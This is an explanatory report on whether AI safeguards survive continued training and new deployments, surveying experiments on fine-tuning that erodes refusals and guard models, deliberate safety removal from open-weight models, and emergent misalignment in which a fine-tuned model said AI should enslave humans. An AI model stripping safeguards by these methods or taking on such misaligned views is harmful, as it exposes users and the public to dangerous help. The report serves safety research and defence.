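# Do AI safeguards hold when systems keep learning from internet data and take on new uses?

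## Safeguards, and the ways AI systems learn from the internet

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines, for example, to explain how to make a nerve agent. They place others around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, software that monitors for abuse, and rules about who may open an account. Developers test the system before release, but the results describe the model as it was then. Afterward, developers retrain the model on newer text, customers adapt it to their own business, engineers connect it to search engines and stored notes, and people use it for tasks that no one tested. Any of these changes could affect whether the safeguards still work.

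In ordinary software, a programmer can write a rule that stays the same while colleagues change the rest of the code. A language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time, has no separate place for such a rule. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training. The same weights produce refusals, grammar and arithmetic, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that nothing shields the refusals from change when training resumes. A commercial model is usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. While the weights stay frozen, users get the same model that a government institute examined. If the model keeps learning after release, the Initiative argues, the test result gradually becomes less valid.

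### How developers make a model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model then learns to predict text. The training program shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, says pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any document, whether a recipe or an extremist pamphlet, and has no particular tendency to refuse.

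Later training makes the model usable. The developer trains it to imitate good example answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, it can also supply the reward. For other tasks, people rate the answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

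Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, often by someone other than its developer. As in earlier training, the model's weights change to fit the new examples. The starting model is the safety-trained model before any fine-tuning, and most experiments on whether safety lasts compare a later version with it.

A model is only one part of the AI system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content processing and web access. Some safeguards belong to the model and others to the system, and either can change without affecting the other.

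### The layers of safeguard

AI developers combine several safeguards, a common strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence-in-depth. The report draws the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request has to pass through a hole in all of them.

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Deciding what to remove is difficult because the data run to trillions of tokens in many languages, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. For example, a text that helps defenders find holes in software also helps attackers find them.

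Safety training aims to control what a model does with any dangerous knowledge it may have. Besides human ratings, developers use adversarial training. They write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and then train the model to refuse them. Developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, so they have to do more training when new jailbreaks appear.

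A guard model is a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, distinguishes "online" use, when people are waiting for an answer and screening must be quick, from "offline" use, when the same kind of classifier helps clean training data. Whoever sets up a guard model must also choose how readily it flags content. In a September 2026 document on its model Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had chosen a wide margin on cybersecurity, even though this blocks some harmless requests.

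Guard models typically judge a message or a reply. Monitoring also covers a user's conduct over time, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the computations inside the model. If a person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks each in a separate conversation, only someone watching the whole account has a chance of seeing the pattern. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, operators can also limit what the software may access or require a person to approve certain actions.

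Account rules determine who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A safety result for one product therefore may not apply to the other.

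These layers also appear in regulation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must adopt safety measures. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces examples from the code, including filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and opening access in stages.

Control over the safeguard layers depends on who holds the model's weights. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, and downloading them removes some of the layers.

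| Safeguard | Who controls it | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer, before pretraining | Remains as missing knowledge, which a user can try to teach back |
| Safety training | The developer, then anyone able to change the weights | Remains at first, open to alteration |
| Guard model | Whoever runs the system | Optional |
| Monitoring | Whoever runs the system | The developer's monitoring ends |
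| Account rules | The company that provides access | No longer enforceable by refusing service; licence terms may remain |

A developer can publish a guard model together with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially switch the guard off. The developer also loses the ability to recall the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

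Fine-tuning as a paid service falls between the two extremes. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them using its own computers, and the customer can use the fine-tuned model but doesn't receive its weights. The developer can still inspect the uploaded data and screen the model's answers, but it no longer decides alone what the weights contain.

### How internet data reaches a system

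Data from the internet and from users can enter a system by seven routes, and not all of them touch the weights.

| Route | Who chooses the data | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web crawls | The developer | Yes |
| Periodic updates | The developer | Usually, in a new version |
| User feedback and chats | Users supply it, the developer selects | Yes, at the next round of training |
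| Customers' fine-tuning | The customer | Yes, in the customer's version |
| Search and retrieval at run time | Whoever sets up the search, and the writers of the pages | No |
| Stored memory | The system and its users | No |
| Weight updates during use | Largely whoever happens to use the system | Yes, continually |

A hypothetical online furniture shop wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and refunds, so it rents a model from a large developer, whose training began with a web crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for example, reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 included more than ten trillion tokens of text, from sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, licensed collections, printed works and text written by other AI models. Some of the material dated from July 2026, the month of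 release. Anthropic reports using filtering, scoring and blocking to keep illegal content out. The shop's model will have been trained on woodworking forums from such a crawl, and very likely also on advice about cheating shops out of refunds.

Some months later the developer releases a new version, trained partly on newer pages. The shop may have little choice about switching to it. OpenAI, for instance, normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost. A furniture shop's representative requests are about sofas, so its staff would have no particular reason to test dangerous ones.

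The new version may also reflect how people used the old one. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from users who press its feedback buttons or otherwise allow their data to be used, and it may add data from its employees' use of internal models. Strangers' opinions about what makes a good answer can therefore influence the furniture assistant without the shop doing anything.

The shop now fine-tunes the model on five thousand transcripts from its best human agents, training it to answer as they did. This is benign fine-tuning, because the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken a safeguard. Access to hosted fine-tuning has narrowed lately. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their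 base models. Microsoft, however, extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for current customers in February 2026. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens processed. A shop that prefers an open-weight model can do the training on its own machines.

Once in service, the assistant looks up information to answer questions. When a customer asks whether a chair is safe for a toddler, the system fetches the manufacturer's page and adds its text to the model's input alongside the question. The model's weights don't change, but the page's writer now has some influence over the answer. Any false claim or planted instruction on the page also enters the input. Memory works in a similar way, using saved notes instead of web pages. After one conversation, the system saves a line such as "this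 customer may return goods without a receipt" and reads it back the next time. The assistant may therefore behave differently in June than it did in March, even though the model is the same.

Finally, a developer could let the model's weights change during use, so that every answer a customer accepts or rejects adjusts them a little. There would then be no finished version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that the most advanced models were not yet learning this way at scale. It uses the term "continual learning" only for changes to weights, while the wider sense covers all learning during use, including stored memory. The distinction matters for repair because an operator can delete a bad page or note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one bad pattern from the weights.

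### Erosion, removal and gaps

When the furniture assistant does something harmful, there are quite different stories about how it got there.

A model's safeguards may erode when it is trained further. Suppose a shop trains a developer's model on polite transcripts about sofas, and the model then complies with a request it used to decline. Nobody wanted this change, and nobody may notice it, because the shop tests only how the model handles refunds and deliveries. Safety drift is any change in a model's measured safety, for better or worse, after someone adapts the model or it continues learning.

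Someone may also have removed the safeguard on purpose, by training the model until it stopped refusing. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) distinguishes this adversarial fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning, as do Casper and colleagues. Both change the model's weights, but an adversary chooses data to remove the safeguard, checks the result, and tries again if it fails.

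In the remaining case, the safeguard is intact but never covered the situation. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse in conversation, mostly in English. Without any change to the model's weights, the shop might then let it issue refunds and send e-mail, or open a branch whose customers write in a language that was rare in the training data. Many jailbreaks exploit similar gaps, except that someone searches for them deliberately.

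Erosion, removal and gaps each require different evidence. A researcher can show erosion by comparing a model's responses to the same requests before and after training. Studying removal requires an attacker with a stated budget, and finding a gap requires testing one unchanged model in different settings. Real deployments seldom separate these causes cleanly. If a company fine-tunes its assistant and gives it an email account in the same week, it cannot tell from a single bad message which change was responsible.

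### What "hold" can mean in numbers

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. In a hypothetical example, a starting model declines 190 of 200 requests, a refusal rate of 95 per cent, and the fine-tuned version declines 170 of the same 200, or 85 per cent. The drift is ten percentage points. The measure is easy to run and repeat, but it can mislead in several ways. A model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent and is useless, so a careful test also includes harmless requests. A model damaged by training may produce gibberish instead of refusing, which lowers the rate even though the model gives no harmful help. The rate also depends on how the researcher recognises a refusal. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" will miss refusals worded differently, and will count a reply as a refusal even if it apologises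 and then supplies the instructions.

Judged harmfulness addresses part of this problem. A person, or more often another AI model with written criteria, reads each answer and scores how much harm it could do. The scores can show whether twenty newly answered requests produced vague paragraphs or working recipes. But they depend on the judge, whose mistakes affect the result, and the criteria vary between studies, so a 3 in one paper may not mean the same as a 3 in another. Results on either measure also depend on whether the researcher tested the model alone or the whole system, because a guard model can catch answers that the model inside no longer refuses to give.

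Neither number is much of a guide to what a determined adversary could do. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can therefore only make this harder. On that assumption, the thing to measure is tamper resistance, which is how much data, computing or money it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model's weights. Stanford HAI counts training examples and dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, counts tokens and training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. Converting between these units requires knowing the size of the model and the price of computing.

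A cost figure also needs an end point, a refusal rate or harmfulness score at which the researcher counts the safeguard as undone. For safety training, it may be enough that the model is willing to answer, but for data filtering the model must also be competent, because an attacker still has to teach a willing model the subject. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on the true cost, since a more skilful attacker might have done it for less.

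## Experiments: fine-tuning on ordinary data

Most later work builds on an experiment from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that already refused most harmful requests, fine-tuned them on different datasets, and tested them on the same requests before and after. The models were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. Both are now obsolete, but researchers still use the before-and-after design.

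The team assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so vague or half-helpful answers don't count.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. Another ten examples, designed to make the model obedient, raised the rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent, although a moderation filter flagged none of them. The researchers also trained on three ordinary datasets, for one epoch (one pass through the data) each. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with suitable answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train language models to discuss images.

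| Ordinary training data | Model | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instructions to the model, which the team kept the same before and after training. Ordinary data did some damage in every case, though much less than the ten hostile examples. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a fully harmful answer to nearly one request in three, up from about one in eighteen. In both models, harmful answers increased more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, so a test confined to other topics would have missed much of the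 change.

Qi and colleagues then mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 21.8 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. With 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, so the extra examples did not lower the rate further, and it was still about four times what it had been before fine-tuning.

### A clinical assistant, before and after

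In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, software for measuring and repairing the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's refusals. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant.

A test of medical knowledge alone would not have shown that fine-tuning had weakened the assistant's safeguards. Its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. The share of requests it did not refuse therefore more than tripled, from 13 to 42.5 per cent, and it began answering questions about how to make illegal drugs.

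The fine-tuned model did not give useful help with all the requests it failed to refuse. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither refusing nor answering. The share of requests that got harmful help is therefore at most 42.5 per cent, and could be a good deal lower.

The team then tried to restore the refusals without retraining the assistant. The simplest repair, called Task Arithmetic, requires a third model: a copy of the starting model with extra training on people's preferences between answers, which makes it more inclined to refuse. Subtracting the starting model's weights from this safer copy's gives a direction of change, and the repair moves the fine-tuned model a little way along it:

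repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safer copy's weights − starting model's weights)

The repair adds a fraction α of the difference. At α = 0.2, it takes about three seconds. SafeMerge and RESTA are variations on the same idea. In SafeMerge, the size of the adjustment is set separately for each layer.

| Version of the model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
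| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Repaired with Task Arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| Repaired with RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| Repaired with SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge did best. It restored about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench and most of those lost on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests, without reducing medical accuracy. The repaired assistant still failed to refuse 28 per cent of HarmBench requests, over twice the starting model's share. RESTA left the model with a worse AdvBench result than it had before the repair. In a separate run, applying Task Arithmetic at full strength cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and medical accuracy to 20.7 per cent, below chance on four-option questions. Anyone using these repairs has to tune them against tests of both refusal and medical accuracy.

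In a wider comparison, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. Most recent experiments also use it. They averaged refusal rates over seven benchmarks (standard test sets), and the table gives the change in that average in percentage points.

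| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused less than before, but the size of the drop is very hard to predict. Training on programming exercises didn't affect Qwen3-4B's safety but badly weakened Llama-3.2-3B's. Maths data did little harm to any of the four models, while general instructions, such as those in Dolly, harmed them all. Each figure comes from a single training run of one epoch, so small differences between them mean little.

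The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of HarmBench requests but 22.1 per cent of AdvBench requests. A team's decision to release the model could therefore have depended on which benchmark it used.

A public benchmark may also miss the harm that matters most in a particular business. In a second demonstration, fine-tuning a model on 1,035 loan decisions reduced its refusal rate on general harmful requests only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, the share of answers with justifications that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 per cent. The starting model had refused only 8.3 per cent of those prompts, so fine-tuning worsened a weakness that the developer's safety training had not fixed.

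### Languages and personal data

Most of this testing is in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with the help of an AI model, translated them into eight other languages, and used each version to fine-tune six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. With repeated runs and varied settings, they evaluated 357 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in both English and the language of the fine-tuning. The score measures compliance, so a higher number is worse.

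Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2 per cent of the English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5 per cent after fine-tuning in English, and 76.8 per cent after fine-tuning on the same material in Hindi. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2 per cent to 69.8 per cent after English and 36.5 per cent after Hindi. The Qwen model also became less willing to follow harmless instructions, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged it rather than made it safer.

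Results from a larger Gemma model, with four billion weights, show the risk of testing only in English. Fine-tuning in English hardly changed its answers to English requests, but the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the starting model. The training settings were fairly aggressive. A gentler run reduced the effect but did not remove it, and Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests still rose from 30.2 to 44.1 per cent after fine-tuning on English data. The size of the effect in a real business would depend on training settings that its engineers probably choose without considering safety.

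In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh (2026) fine-tuned open models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support, data much like the furniture shop's transcripts. One version of the data kept customers' personal details, another removed them, and a third kept them but swapped the speakers' roles. Before training, the models gave a firm, good-quality refusal to 42.6 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests on average. Afterward, the figure was below 10 per cent.

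The drop was worst when the data included personal details. More than a tenth of those models' answers to harmful requests contained both harmful content and leaked personal information. Some of the models also produced sensitive identifiers when asked philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but didn't reliably restore the refusals. Choudhari and Singh conclude that stripping personal data from transcripts is a safety measure as well as a legal duty. That seems right, though their models also refused less often after training on data without personal details.

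A refusal test can't detect every loss like this. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied contextual privacy, the sense of what information is appropriate to share in a given setting. For instance, a patient's diagnosis may go to a pharmacist but shouldn't go to the patient's employer. They fine-tuned six models, some open-weight and some closed, and found that harmless data could destroy this judgement. The models shared information inappropriately with software tools and carried it from one context into another. The data that caused this included emotional conversations, examples of proactive helpfulness, and debugging code that printed a program's internal variables. In one example, a model trained on emotional-support chats stopped respecting boundaries in unrelated situations. Scores on standard safety and capability tests stayed high, so a company that relied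 on them would have had no warning.

### A small helping of web text

In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, used ordinary web pages to undo much of OpenAI's later training of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released less than two weeks earlier. This was deliberate removal rather than accidental erosion, but he used about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and had not selected them for harmful content. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), the training took four days on eight high-end chips.

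The resulting model continued text freely instead of reasoning through a request, and produced material that the original refused, including instructions for building a weapon. Some of the earlier training survived, as the model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when a user formatted the text as a conversation with an assistant. Morris gave VentureBeat no refusal rates, so his result cannot be compared with the experiments above. It does show that this change takes a tiny amount of web text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, at least when someone chooses the training settings for that purpose.

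### Guard models that erode

A company might use a guard model to catch whatever its fine-tuned assistant no longer refuses. The guard model is also a language model, and the company may fine-tune it too so that it understands the company's field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained each of three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca.

IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts (85 per cent) before fine-tuning and none afterwards. The researchers identified refusals by keywords, and classed all of the fine-tuned model's outputs as ambiguous, neither a refusal nor harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard went from one refusal (5 per cent) to three (15 per cent). A guard model's usual job is to give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", so searching for refusal phrases is a poor test of whether it still works. Llama Guard's low score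 before fine-tuning also suggests this.

A larger and more informative test of the third model, WildGuard, used a different model as judge and prompts from four benchmarks. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2 per cent before fine-tuning to 17.1 per cent after it. When the researchers added a training penalty for disrupting the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, the share fell to 3.6 per cent, lower than the original rate. Fine-tuning can therefore make a guard model less effective, but a developer who knows this may be able to prevent it.

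Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are more fragile than general-purpose ones. They compare Granite Guardian's fall of 85 points with a fall of about 55 that they attribute to the 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues. But the largest change from ordinary data in that experiment's main results was 26.3 points, on a different measure. The case that guard models are especially fragile is weak because it rests on one striking result from 20 prompts and a comparison that doesn't hold.

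Some safeguards are classifiers that check a model's internal numbers instead of its text. They can fail if an update changes those numbers, even if the safeguard itself stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such a shift in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding small disturbances. A change equivalent to rotating the numbers by about one degree cut the classifier's score from 85 to 50 per cent, where 50 is no better than chance, and it made 72 per cent of its mistakes with high confidence. The simulation does not show whether real updates cause disturbances of this kind.

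### Flawed code and emergent misalignment

In all these cases the model becomes worse at declining or screening requests. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a stranger effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

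On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving a bored user dangerous suggestions. It gave no such answers before fine-tuning. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better estimate of how often such behaviour would occur. "Emergent misalignment" refers to this spread from a narrow kind of bad example to broadly bad conduct.

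In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the context in which the assistant supplied it must matter. The model that showed the effect still refused most direct requests for harmful help, unlike a model trained to comply, so a refusal test before and after fine-tuning would have revealed little of the problem.

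In a later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the team reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for GPT-4.1, a newer model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent 99 per cent of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. A team at OpenAI also reproduced it in 2025, and found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

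Flawed code isn't strictly benign data, since the assistant's answers would harm the people who used them. Real code has bugs, so a company could easily upload flawed code without noticing. But every example in the experiment was flawed, and few companies' archives are that bad.

### Disputes over measurement

The results so far suggest that fine-tuning nearly always weakens safeguards. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt that in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that researchers often stop training at an arbitrary point, while a real developer continues until the model does its job well. If safety changes during training, the result could depend on when researchers stop.

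They therefore chose four datasets with answers that a program can check: school maths problems, two sets of science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They added Alpaca as a fifth because so many others had used it. They trained four models of one to eight billion weights on each dataset for five epochs, with four combinations of settings. After each epoch, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions from four sources, and Llama Guard judged whether the answers were harmful.

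Harmful answers generally became more common in the first and second epochs, then rarer. By the fifth epoch, when the models were usually best at their tasks, both eight-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as they had before fine-tuning. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave them more often on average. Qwen-3-4B gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning on some tasks. Its rate was 27.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 8.5 per cent in the version that was most accurate at maths.

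The main results on benign data from Qi and colleagues, the SafeTune comparison and the main multilingual results all come from models trained for a single epoch, which is about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues found safety at its worst. Some of the drift in those earlier results might have shrunk with more training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers with more training, and developers can't rely on it.

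They also found that Llama Guard judged many meaningless replies unsafe. One of the science datasets has multiple-choice answers, so it trains a model to reply with a single letter, and some of the Qwen models then replied to harmful questions in the same way. Qwen-3-4B's measured rate of harmful answers after this training was 48.7 per cent, but much of that was nonsense. The researchers recommend reporting a measure of coherence next to every safety score, so that readers can tell whether a model's answers are harmful or just incoherent.

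Even when answers were coherent, whether a model seemed safer after training could depend on the test. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than its starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of unambiguously harmful prompts from another collection, BeaverTails. Results for refusal and harmfulness could also differ, because a model can comply with a request without giving dangerous help. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its compliance rose while its judged harmfulness fell, so a report could accurately describe it as either less safe or safer, depending on the measure.

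The proposed remedies have the same problem. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the results of fine-tuning to stay close to the original safety training, cut harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B on one science task from 10.8 to 6.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 46.3 per cent. A company that paid for fine-tuning to improve accuracy might not accept that loss.

How a company runs its fine-tuning service may also affect whether safeguards hold. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service. The open models in the same study became more harmful, but GPT-4o-mini became safer on average, although its scores varied widely. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had built protections into the process. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had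 become much less safe after fine-tuning on the same two datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the difference between the two GPT models' results comes from the protections and how much from the models themselves.

### Checking the judge against people

In November 2026, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (*Lost in Refusal*, 2026) had people read a model's answers to check whether an automatic judge was right. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual open-weight model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They registered their main predictions before running the training three times, and used the guard model Qwen3Guard to flag unsafe answers to 291 harmful requests in each language.

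The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent, while the researchers detected no change in English. The Korean rate was still about 18 per cent when they left Korean out of the training data, so poor Korean examples don't explain the rise. A company that trains and tests only in English could therefore harm its Korean customers without seeing any sign of trouble.

Next, three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the runs without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, roughly 40 to 75 per cent of the 14.1-point rise implied by the guard model's figures for that run. One of the researchers had also read a sample and detected no rise, but knew what the team expected.

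After fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers that the guard model flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points even on harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous. This also suggests that the guard model overstated the increase in harmful answers. Part of the rise on harmless prompts may have come from a change in style. If the same error affected the harmful requests, the average increase across the three runs would shrink from 12.7 to 7.2 points, which is in line with the human readings.

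On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the guard model measured an even larger increase in Korean, from 19.2 to 40.3 per cent. Two human readers detected a rise and two didn't. Nikkumbh and colleagues call the effect likely but not established. The same caution would suit many earlier results that no person has checked.

They also tested a simple repair: mixing five copies of 47 of the starting model's refusals into the training data. In the two runs they compared, this reduced flagged Korean answers to about 6 per cent, close to the original level, but refusals of harmless English prompts rose from 9.6 to about 15 per cent. The 47 added refusals came from the same benchmark as the test, and no one has read the repaired model's answers, so the improvement could be smaller than it appears.

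### From cause to practice

None of these disputes undermines the finding that fine-tuning causes the changes. Each experiment compared models before and after fine-tuning, and the teams that repeated their training runs saw the main effects again. Nikkumbh and colleagues also altered Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had altered them, and this hardly changed how often its Korean answers were flagged. A random change of that size is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which depends on the particular changes that training makes.

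It is much less certain how far the finding extends. Most of the models fine-tuned on benign data are open-weight and have eight billion weights or fewer. Hawkins and colleagues saw smaller swings in models of three or four billion weights than in those of about one billion, which hints that size helps, but the clinical and programming examples show large losses at three billion and above. Companies that run such small models themselves, on a phone or an office server, have the most reason to rely on these results. There is much less evidence about large commercial models, and the two OpenAI models that outsiders fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly moved in opposite directions.

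## Theory: why further training weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even when the data have nothing to do with refusing. Training may change the opening words of the model's answers, overwrite weights that refusals depend on, take a path through the possible weights that weakens refusals, or weaken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

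### Refusal in the first few words

Each token that a model chooses for its answer depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few choices. They compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with the pretrained model from which Meta made it. They gave both models the same harmful answers to 330 requests, cut off at successive points, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position k in the answer is:

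D(k) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives token v at that position, q(v) is the pretrained model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

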